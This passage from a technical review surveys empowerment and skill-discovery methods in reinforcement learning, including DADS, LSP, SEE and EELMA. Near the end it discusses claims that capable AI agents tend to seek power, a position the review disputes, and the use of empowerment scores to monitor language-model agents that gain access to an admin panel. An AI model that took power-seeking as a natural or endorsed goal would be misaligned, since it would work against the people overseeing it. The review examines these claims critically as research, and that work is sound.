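| the same, and four skills that move two cells | 3 | 729 | 73 | 6.19 | 6 |
| the same, and four skills that move five cells | 3 | 729 | 125 | 6.97 | 15 |
| stay and the five-cell skills only | 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 |
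| stay, unit moves and a skill that returns to its start | 3 | 216 | 25 | 4.64 | 3 |

For a similar amount of search, adding the five-cell skills lets the planner reach three times as many final cells as looking four unit moves ahead. There are 129 combinations of a long and a short displacement that fit into three choices, and only four pairs of these combinations end in the same cell. For example, the agent can reach the third cell to the right with three unit moves, or with one five-cell skill to the right and two unit moves back.

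Three five-cell skills take 15 steps, and they let a planner that examines 729 sequences reach 125 cells. The skills do not extend what the agent could do in principle, because an agent with unit moves can reach any of 481 cells (8.91 bits) in 15 steps, including those 125. But finding all 481 by listing every sequence of unit moves would mean examining $5^{15}$ of them, or about 30 billion. This comparison exaggerates the benefit for a planner that records which cells it has already reached, because it would not need to examine every ordering of the same moves. Robots gain less from such a record, since their states are continuous and rarely repeat exactly.

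Mutual information between single skills and their results is the same for the two-cell and five-cell skills, because either set, together with the unit moves and staying, gives nine different results, or 3.17 bits. The difference appears only when the planner combines skills, which the objectives in most skill-discovery methods do not measure. Distance objectives such as METRA's would favour the longer skills, but they could also drop the unit moves, and the planner could then reach only 25 cells instead of 125.

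The planner with only the five-cell skills has as many bits of empowerment as the one with only unit moves, but the cells it can reach are five times as far apart. Unit moves can reach any of the 25 cells within three steps of the start, while the long skills can reach only the starting cell among them. If the goal is a distant landmark on the coarser grid, only the long skills can reach it.

### Searching over skills instead of actions

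*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* uses this kind of search in its planning experiments on the simulated ant. With DADS's predictive network $q(s' \mid s, z)$, a planner can simulate a sequence of skills before the robot moves. The planner samples sequences because the skill labels are continuous and it cannot list every combination.

1. Keep a normal distribution over labels for each of the $H_P$ places in the plan.
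2. Draw $K$ plans from these distributions and use $q$ to predict the total reward $r_k$ of each. Every skill lasts $H_Z$ steps, so a plan covers $H_P \times H_Z$ steps.
3. Move the mean of each distribution towards the labels in the plans with the highest predicted rewards:
$$\mu_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\beta r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta r_j}}\; z_{k,i}$$
where $z_{k,i}$ is the label in place $i$ of plan $k$, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best plans.
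4. After a few rounds, run the first skill for $H_Z$ steps, observe the new state, and plan again.

Planning again after each skill is a form of model-predictive control, and it lets the robot correct errors before they accumulate.

The ant had to walk to goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. The score was its distance from the goal, averaged over the episode and divided by the initial distance. The researchers compared DADS with a leading model-based method that planned over the ant's ordinary actions. They trained one version of that method's model on random movement, one on attempts to reach random goals from the test range, and one on attempts to reach the exact test goal. Planning with DADS skills, without any practice on the task, clearly outperformed all three. Continuous skill labels also worked better than a set of separate skills.

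Better experience is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since one of the competing models had practised with the test goal. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shorter search, because predicting where a practised gait leads may also be easier than predicting the effect of arbitrary joint movements. The researchers had also limited the information used for skill learning to the ant's position, which suits a navigation task.

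Another test shows why a planner needs reliable skills. A second policy learned to choose among skills to take the ant to a goal. It succeeded with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, although DIAYN's classifier had also received only the ant's position. Repeated runs of the same DIAYN skill spread out much more widely than runs of a DADS skill. A plan becomes less reliable with each unreliable skill added. If each skill has its predicted result 90% of the time, all three skills in a fixed sequence do so 73% of the time. At 60% per skill, the figure is 22%.

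The second policy with DADS skills eventually did about as well as the planner, but it needed 200,000 additional samples for each goal. In this test, search reduced the practice needed for new goals but did little to improve the final result.

The researchers also compared the planner with a policy trained directly to reach goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. The two performed comparably within that range. Beyond it, the policy got worse suddenly and the planner gradually. When the only reward was for arriving, the policy could not navigate at all, but for goals up to about 20 metres away, the planner did about as well as it had with a reward for getting closer.

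### Planning one skill at a time

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) combines search over skills with a learned model of the environment. Its method, Learning Skills for Planning (LSP), adds a skill label to Dreamer, a method that trains a policy on imagined experience. A low-level policy chooses the actions for each skill, and a planner chooses the skill. The planner samples 16 labels, predicts the value of each, keeps the best four, and draws the next 16 from a distribution fitted to those four. After four rounds, it has evaluated 64 candidates.

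The skills in LSP are only partly unsupervised, because the low-level policy receives the task reward as well as a mutual information reward, which discourages it from ignoring the label. In the default settings, each skill lasts ten steps and the planner also looks ten steps ahead, so every plan contains a single skill. A separate network estimates the value of what happens after those ten steps. These experiments therefore test choosing one skill by search more than combining several.

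LSP matched or outperformed Dreamer on every task, in tests with four types of simulated robot and three runs per experiment. It also outperformed HIRO, a method in which a learned higher-level policy directs a lower-level one, and a version of LSP that picked its skills at random. In a transfer test, a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk, then had to walk to a goal. LSP reached a reward of 500 after 70,000 steps and Dreamer after 130,000. Keeping the low-level policy fixed during the second task worked as well or slightly better, so the robot could reuse its skills and change only how it chose among them.

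On the original task of standing up and walking, LSP learned more slowly without the mutual information reward but still faster than Dreamer. Distinguishable skills thus account for part of its advantage on this task, and other features of the method account for the rest.

An additional experiment did require longer plans. A robot that had practised among randomly placed obstacles had to reach a goal behind obstacles arranged in a cove, where walking straight towards the goal leads into a dead end. Xie and colleagues made each skill last 30 steps and planned 120 steps ahead, so each plan contained four skills. With LSP, the robot explored the whole area and reached the goal several times, while with Dreamer it stayed near its starting point. The robot received a reward only on reaching the goal, so the planner had little to guide it until the robot had found the goal. They attribute the result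 to exploration with skills.

### Building skills from other skills

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), by Levy and co-authors, extends the horizon by stacking several levels of skills. At each level, a skill is an instruction to reach a particular goal, such as a position on the floor. The method learns both the policy that reaches the goals and the region from which it draws them. Its objective at a starting state $s_0$ is

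$$H(Z \mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(Z \mid s_0, S_n)\right]$$

where $q$ is a normal distribution of fixed width around the state $S_n$ in which the skill ends. The first term rewards a larger region of goals, and the second rewards ending close to the chosen goal. This is another lower bound on the mutual information between skill and final state. Because $q$ is fixed in advance, skills receive useful feedback even while they overlap, which a classifier that has not yet learned to separate them cannot provide.

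The lowest level uses the robot's ordinary actions, and each higher level acts by choosing a goal for the level below. If the lowest level has 20 steps to reach a goal and each of the next two levels can choose ten goals in a row, one skill at the top can last up to $20 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}000$ steps. Once the skills are trained, another policy learns to reach given goals by choosing top-level skills. The agent does not search through possible plans, so the experiments test whether stacking skills makes long tasks easier to learn.

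The most informative comparison uses the ant in an open area of 800 by 800 units. An agent with two levels of skills and one with three both had up to 20,000 steps per task, but divided them differently. With two levels, the policies had to learn sequences of up to 50, 40 and 10 choices, and with three levels, sequences of up to 20, 10, 10 and 10. The agent with three levels came closer to its goals over four training runs, with 400 goals per run. The farthest goals took more than 13 minutes of movement to reach. Two levels also did better than one in the smaller environments.

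In the smallest environments, one level of this method solved tasks on which DIAYN, DADS and a related method failed. The paper also reports that the ant's largest area is 40,000 times the size of the 4 by 4 area in DIAYN's published results and about 700 times the 30 by 30 area that DADS partly covered. Those experiments differed in settings and training, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one between two and three levels. The method also needs a simulator to practise its higher-level skills, and in these tests the researchers chose the position of the robot's torso as the space of goals.

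### Skills as a way to explore

Skills can improve an agent's results by changing what it encounters while it learns, as well as by making planning easier. In the open grid, the agent's root-mean-square distance from its start is 3.9 cells after 15 random unit moves and 8.7 cells after three random five-cell skills, which take the same time. An agent with skills could therefore find a distant reward sooner even if it never planned with them.

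*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) attributes most of the measured benefit of hierarchy to this effect. The experiments used four tasks in which the ant had to get through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block to a target. The main hierarchical method was HIRO, whose higher-level policy sets a new target position every ten steps. HIRO performed well on these tasks, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

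To separate exploration from learning, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent, an ordinary agent that chose single actions but drew 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If choosing among skills made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have done worse than the hierarchical agent. It did about as well on three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the maze, provided that it learned from the rewards of several steps at a time. That technique alone had not helped an ordinary agent without the shared experience.

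The researchers then imitated the hierarchy's exploration without using a hierarchy. One method alternated between an agent that pursued the task and one that walked to random positions. The other trained five agents on the same task and picked one at random to act for several steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. The first fell short in a maze with a block, and the second on the task with an obstructing block. Both usually did better when an agent stayed in control for several steps instead of one. Nachum and colleagues add that in a fully observed Markov decision process, a policy that decides at every step can be as good as any hierarchical one. Similarly, unit moves can reach the 481 cells in the grid without any skills.

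Nachum and colleagues' explanation applies most directly where an agent learns a new task by practising with its skills, as in LSP and the last stage of *Hierarchical Empowerment*. It does not fully account for the DADS planner, which reached new goals at test time by choosing among predicted outcomes, without further learning. Good exploration may still have helped DADS learn its skills and predictions earlier. Nachum and colleagues studied learned higher-level policies, not planners that search with a model. They did not test whether skills transfer across tasks, though they suggest that transfer may be another benefit of hierarchy.

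### What additional skills can cost

Each new skill gives the planner another choice at every point in the plan. With a budget of 729 sequences, a planner can look three choices ahead if it has nine choices at each point, two ahead if it has 27, and only one ahead if it has 729. A useless skill can therefore reduce control. In the grid, a planner that can only stay or make unit moves can look four choices ahead on this budget and find 41 cells. Adding a skill that ends where it started raises the number of four-choice sequences from 625 to 1,296, which exceeds the budget. The planner can then look only three choices ahead and finds 25 cells, a loss of 0.71 bits.

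Sampling avoids listing every sequence of skills, but searching a larger set of skills still takes more computation. LSP describes each skill with only three numbers. Xie and colleagues call this a key limitation, because more complex robot skills may need many dimensions, which would make their search impractical. A method that adds more distinguishable skills may raise mutual information and still leave a planner with limited search worse off.

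A plan can also fail because a skill behaves differently outside the states in which the agent practised it. For example, if a wall blocks the second cell to the agent's right, a skill that normally moves it five cells right will stop after one. A model trained only on open floor will still predict five, so the planner may choose a route that the agent cannot follow. Replanning lets the agent notice the error, but unless the model changes, the planner may choose the same skill again. The successful transfer in LSP is limited evidence on this point because the robot kept the same body and the environments were similar.

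The problem can arise within a single plan, since each skill starts where the previous one ended. If the agent practised only from the centre of a room, it may never have run its second skill from the edge. *Hierarchical Empowerment* addresses this by running its own higher-level skills during training, saving the states in which the lower-level skills begin, and practising from those states. This doesn't help with mazes, because the method draws its goals from a rectangular region. In an H-shaped maze, that region could not grow into the side corridors without including unreachable places behind the walls, so the agent learned no skills that went beyond the corridor in which it started.

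Finally, the goal may lie between the places where the skills end. With only the five-cell skills, the agent can stop only at every fifth cell, so a goal two cells up and two to the right is four steps from the nearest place it can reach. More search does not help, because every combination of these skills ends on the same coarse grid. Continuous labels can fill the gaps if the results change smoothly with the label, as they largely did for the DADS ant's walking directions. Otherwise the agent needs its ordinary actions for the last few steps, and the planner has to search through those as well.

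## Agents rewarded for reaching empowered states

An agent that has finished learning its skills can still gain control by moving to a state where more of them work. A skill for walking five cells to the right has no effect when a wall is directly to the agent's right, and a skill for pushing a block has no effect in an empty room. To find states where more skills work, the agent needs to estimate how much control it would have in each state it might enter.

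An agent can use its skills to estimate empowerment if they are varied enough. In the corridor, the skills "left twice" and "right twice" give the same estimate at the centre and at the left end, so the agent would have no reason to leave the end. Adding "stay" makes the estimate higher at the centre than at the left end, so a reward based on it would lead the agent to the centre.

### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

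Two earlier methods estimate empowerment from fixed action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende's variational information maximisation (VIM), from 2015, trains a decoder $q(a \mid s, s')$ to infer the action sequence $a$ from the starting state $s$ and the outcome $s'$. For a given decoder, the best probabilities for the sequences are

$$\omega(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log q(a \mid s, s')\right]\right)$$

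where $Z(s)$ makes them add up to one. The logarithm of $Z(s)$ is the estimate of the state's empowerment.

For example, nine two-step sequences start from the centre of the slip-free corridor. Suppose the decoder gives equal probability to all sequences that end in the same cell. Three sequences have a probability of 1/3, four have 1/2 and two have 1. The nine probabilities add up to 5, which gives the correct value of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The sum has too many terms when sequences are long, so VIM trains another network to approximate it.

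LatentGCE, by Zhao and co-authors (2021), predicts outcomes instead of inferring actions. It encodes states and action sequences as vectors so that the outcome is a linear function of the action vector plus normally distributed noise. The capacity of such a channel is known, and in one dimension it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + R)$ bits, where $R$ is the largest permitted signal power divided by the noise power. A ratio of 15 therefore gives 2 bits. The method needs data on many action sequences in highly empowered regions, which becomes harder to collect as the number of dimensions grows.

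*Scaling Empowered Agents* compares LatentGCE and VIM on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. Only LatentGCE correctly gave the highest empowerment to the upright pendulum and to the middle of the box. Each result comes from a single training run.

### One policy for skills and one for positions

Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trains two policies. One carries out skills, and the other, called the seeking policy here, moves to states from which the skills lead to clearly different results. SEE adapts its skill learning from contrastive successor features (CSF). Training repeats these steps:

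1. Run the seeking policy for a fixed number of steps and note the state $s_0$ where it stops.
2. Draw a skill label $z$ at random and run that skill from $s_0$ until the episode ends.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the label from $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$. Its score for a label is
$$f(s_0, s_+, z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, z \cdot (\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0))$$
where $\phi$ is a learned function and $\tau = 0.1$.
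4. Train the skill policy with the reward
$$r = f(s_0, s', z) - \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[e^{f(s_0, s', z')}\right]$$
where $s'$ is the next state and $z'$ a random label.
5. Estimate the empowerment of a state by averaging the predicted returns of eight random skills that start there.
6. Train the seeking policy with this estimate as its reward.

With $\lambda = 1$, the reward in step 4 is the usual difference between the log probability of the correct label given the states and its prior log probability. The average return is then a lower bound on effective empowerment, and so also on potential empowerment. But the second term discourages exploration, and methods such as CSF leave it out of the reward. So SEE starts with $\lambda = 0$, raises it steadily to 1 between 30% and 80% of training, and keeps it there for the rest.

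The researchers prove that refitting the classifier and then improving the skills never lowers the mutual information from a given starting state if the classifier and the policy improvement are exact. They acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions.

In the robot experiments, the classifier also learns from starting states in the middle of a skill. This affects what it measures, because

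$$I(Z; S_0, S_+) = I(Z; S_0) + I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0)$$

and only the last term is the agent's control from $S_0$ onwards. Halfway through a skill, the agent's position already reveals something about the label, so the first term is positive and the estimate can exceed the control that remains. For the survival game Craftax-Classic, the researchers used a stricter version that copies $s_0$ in the simulator and runs newly drawn skills from the copy. The first term is then zero.

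### Choosing what the agent should control

SEE's designers choose which variables the classifier receives, and that choice determines what counts as control. The two policies still receive the full observation. The table lists these choices and the behaviour that followed.

| Environment | What the classifier receives | Steps of practice | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42 state variables | 500 million | walks to the middle of the arena | walk outwards in different directions |
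| AntSoccer | the ball's position | 500 million | walks to the ball | kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | the positions of three cubes | 100 million | moves a gripper behind the cubes | knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | 12 inventory entries | 2 billion | gathers materials and makes tools | build, mine and make more tools |

Ant and AntSoccer put the same robot in the same arena with a ball. The ant heads for the middle of the arena when empowerment is measured over every variable, and for the ball when it is measured over the ball alone. In Craftax-Classic, the researchers left health, hunger and thirst out of the measure because an agent that valued control over its health would benefit from a skill that lowers its health.

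The classifier also has to ignore tiny differences, since a robot could otherwise gain many bits from movements too small to matter. In the robot experiments, the researchers added random noise to the states while training the classifier, so skills had to differ by more than the noise.

SEE and LatentGCE were each trained with five random seeds and VIM with three, and each trained robot was tested in 128 new episodes. The seeking policy ran for 100 steps and the skill for another 300. SEE consistently reached the middle of the arena in Ant, the ball in AntSoccer and the cubes in BuilderBench. VIM hardly moved in either ant environment. LatentGCE hardly moved in Ant, and when it did reach the ball in AntSoccer, it kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant can move it in fewer directions. Both earlier methods disturbed the cubes in BuilderBench but did not stay near them.

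This comparison doesn't isolate the cause of SEE's advantage, because the other two methods used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and committed to fixed sequences of 30 or 100 actions. The researchers also had to write part of the code for both methods, since neither has a complete public version.

### Gathering, building and surviving

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a game in which the player collects resources, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but the agent received no reward for them.

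After a billion steps of practice, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of these achievements per episode. Mohamed and colleagues reported the best earlier result for exploration without a task reward, about 5.5 after the same number of steps, for their method of seeking futures that are hard to predict. SEE's score covers both the 100-step seeking phase and the skill phase, which lasts up to 900 steps.

Two things make the gap of about two achievements less impressive. For every step in the official count, SEE used another 0.9 simulated steps to run skills from copied states, so a billion counted steps took about 1.9 billion steps of simulation. Many achievements also consist of collecting, making or placing items, so defining control in terms of the inventory favours behaviour that the score rewards. The experiment did not include VIM or LatentGCE.

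In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that same state, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy. Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The researchers call this building a house. Other agents avoided or killed zombies and skeletons.

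Each of these examples comes from a single seed. The researchers also show building in the other four seeds, but they selected the episodes and do not report how often building occurred. It is also unclear why the agent builds the house. Placing a table or a plant changes the inventory by using up items, so the agent could have learned to place things without any need for protection.

Survival fits the theory, because a dead agent has no control. A comparison agent, whose only reward was 1 for each step it stayed alive, learned to survive but not to make more complex items. The empowerment reward therefore encouraged more than survival.

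### When the estimate and the behaviour disagree

The researchers also tested variants of SEE with parts removed, running three seeds of each. In one, the skills always started from the beginning of the episode instead of from the state the seeking policy had reached. The agent still learned useful skills from that starting point, but its seeking policy did not reach the middle of the arena or consistently reach the cubes, and the agent unlocked few achievements in the game. Skills practised in one place evidently gave poor estimates of how much control the agent would have elsewhere.

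Another variant replaced the difference $\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0)$ with a general network that takes both states. In Ant, this gave higher empowerment estimates but worse behaviour. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for SEE, and the trained skills barely moved the ball. Conversely, in Craftax-Classic, the estimates collapsed but the achievement score stayed high when the researchers trained the classifier on states from the middle of skills.

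The choice of $\lambda$ had a similar effect in the game. With $\lambda = 1$ throughout, the agent unlocked far fewer achievements. With $\lambda = 0$ throughout, it unlocked more than nine, the highest score of all, but its reward no longer estimated empowerment. SEE's objective clearly produces interesting behaviour, but it is less clear how much of that behaviour comes from empowerment, since a reward further from the definition did better.

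### Gaining control and spending it

The researchers describe the seeking policy as building up empowerment and the skills as using it up. In BuilderBench, the seeking policy waits behind the cubes, where it could push them in many directions, and the skills then push them. In the game, the agent can make a piece of wood into a table or a sword, but not both. Their illustration uses one seed and four skills per environment, and estimated empowerment rises while the seeking policy is acting.

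A policy that maximises empowerment alone would stay where it has the most options. SEE therefore needs the second policy to use the options the first has gained.

### Practising for control before learning a task

A policy trained to seek empowered states can also be a starting point for learning a task. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, 2025) trained an agent to seek cells with high empowerment in a grid, then trained the same policy to reach a goal. The grid was small enough for them to calculate every cell's empowerment instead of estimating it from skills.

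They first had to choose a horizon. With 32 steps, the agent could reach most cells from anywhere, so empowerment was nearly the same everywhere. With very short horizons, practice helped less. They therefore add up empowerment over many horizons:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is the empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the episode length, and $\lambda$, set to 0.95, gives longer horizons less weight. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in SEE.

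In the corridor, the sum would give an agent in cell 3 a reason to move to the centre. Cell 3 and the centre both have 2.32 bits of empowerment over two steps, but over three steps cell 3 has 2.58 bits and the centre has 2.81. All cells have equal empowerment over eight or more steps, so the terms for those horizons don't affect the ranking.

Schneider and colleagues compared the policy that seeks empowered cells with one that, in each cell, chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity. They trained both, and an agent without earlier practice, using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely if they lead to high rewards. Both kinds of practice helped the agent learn to reach goals faster, and seeking empowered cells helped more. The tests covered every goal cell and used 835 training runs per algorithm.

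Under the theorem by Eysenbach and colleagues, the best starting point is instead the average of the skills that achieve the capacity. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst possible reward and an idealised measure of how hard it is to adapt, while these experiments measured ordinary learning averaged over goals.

The benefit was smaller with a more advanced algorithm in which the agent also learned to predict future rewards, and there was no clear benefit with PPO, a widely used algorithm that is also more advanced. Schneider and colleagues suggest that earlier practice makes learning less noisy, which PPO already does by other means. However, the PPO agent also received images instead of its position and had a new random goal in each episode, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. Practice with five-step empowerment also helped in a grid with random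 movements, but the researchers tested only REINFORCE there.

### Measuring control in language-model agents

Empowerment can also measure what an existing agent does, without training it to seek anything. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, introduces an estimator called EELMA for agents that act through text, such as language models that browse websites. It measures how much the agent's current action $A$ reveals about a later state $S_+$ when the current state $s$ is known:

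$$I(A; S_+ \mid s)$$

This is a form of effective empowerment because it uses the actions the agent chooses instead of searching for the best mix of actions.

EELMA turns the text into vectors. One network then scores how well a later state fits the current state and action, and another scores how well it fits the current state alone. Its empowerment estimate is the average difference between the two scores. The vectors help when the same situation can be described in many ways. In a small grid world with paraphrased text, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting how often each outcome followed each action. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the errors were 0.13 and 0.44 bits.

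The researchers gave the agents varied goals and found that the estimates generally rose with average reward. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Letting the agents remember the last three steps instead of none raised the puzzle estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

They also tested three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, on four websites in WebArena, a simulated web environment. On three of the sites, the correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship. They suggest that the agents' ability to reason about prices limited performance there, since the agents already had relatively high empowerment. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and all three are old by 2026 standards.

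The measure also depends on the agents having varied goals. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero in that state, even if the action is best for its goal, because a fixed action carries no information. An agent that picks at random among several effective actions can score highly while ignoring its instructions. The estimate therefore measures influence, and it tracks competence only when the agent acts differently for different goals.

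In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127 bits. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. The true value for a single action is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the estimates for invalid entries were at least 0.127 bits too low on average.

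Such a score could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important, but they can't tell from the score why the agent did so. Here the assigned tasks required logging in, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power.

### Whether empowerment leads to power-seeking

SEE's agents gather resources because their reward is an estimate of control. A much stronger claim is that a sufficiently capable agent will seek control whatever its reward is. In the theorems about POWER, a tendency of this kind follows from options being useful for many goals. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that it also follows directly from empowerment.

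Their argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own behaviour. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own actions, Hayashi and Takahashi obtain

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}} = \mathcal{E} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right]$$

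where $\mathcal{E}$ is empowerment, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}$ is a lower bound on it, and the sum runs over the coming steps. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the divergence falls to zero and the bound rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment and that power-seeking is a direct consequence.

The conclusion does not follow, because the bound can rise while empowerment stays the same. Similarly, training a skill classifier for longer tightens its bound without changing the skills. Nothing in the equation makes the agent move to a state with larger $\mathcal{E}$.

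The paper's convergence result is evidence against this. Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as AIXI, which maximises only reward. If the highest reward on the Windy Bridge were in the water, where an agent permanently loses all control, an ideal reward-maximising agent would walk in. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computation.

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, claims that if an agent plans far enough ahead, the best plans for almost all goals begin by gaining empowerment. He argues that an AI system could therefore help people by maximising their empowerment instead of its own, without a detailed model of their values. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and co-authors in which an assistant opened a door for another agent without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned less far ahead, it blocked the other agent's path to keep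 that agent out of a tunnel where it would have few options.

Several replies point out that people often want to give up options. One reply, which takes up an objection by Charlie Steiner, is that a system maximising a person's empowerment would favour that person accumulating resources and never spending them. Another gives the example of environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree in protest. It also cites an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because landing reduces the number of places the craft can go.

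Cannell answers that the landing game is too short for the convergence he has in mind. If the lander had limited fuel and years of possible activity after landing, he argues, landing safely would preserve the most options. But he agrees that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, and says this is why the title includes "almost".

The experiments with SEE fit the objection. Its seeking policy waits near the ball or the cubes, and a separate policy has to use the control gained. The experiments are limited evidence about agents that plan over years, because SEE gives little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps ahead. They also show that where the ant goes to gain control depends on which variables the designers count. An AI system that maximised a person's empowerment would need a similar choice of variables, which would depend partly on what the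 person values.

Cannell himself also points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give a person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity therefore counts that wealth as already available, even though nobody can work out the sequence. SEE avoids this problem because it counts only results that the agent's learned skills can produce.

### The limit shared by control and responsiveness

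An agent also has to respond to what it observes. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on later observations. They measure both with a generalised form of directed information and prove that their sum cannot exceed a limit that depends on the possible actions and observations and on the period considered.

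The reason is easiest to see for a complete exchange of $n$ actions $A_{1:n}$ and $n$ observations $O_{1:n}$. An established result on directed information states that

$$I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n})$$

where the first term on the right is the influence of actions on observations and the second is the influence of earlier observations on actions. If each action and each observation is either 0 or 1, ten observations can carry at most 10 bits, so the two kinds of influence cannot add up to more than that.

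Suppose an agent chooses each of ten actions by tossing a coin, and the environment repeats each action back to it. The agent then has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If the environment instead sends random binary digits and the agent copies the previous one, the agent has no empowerment and 9 bits of plasticity, because its first action has no earlier digit to copy.

The limit applies to the influence a particular agent has, so it corresponds more closely to effective than to potential empowerment. An agent far below the limit can increase both its empowerment and how much its actions depend on its observations. On the slippery floor, for example, checking whether a step has succeeded makes the agent's actions depend on what it observes and raises two-step empowerment at the centre from 1.82 to 1.98 bits. An agent near the limit can't increase both, and one with almost the maximum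 empowerment would have to act almost independently of what it observes.
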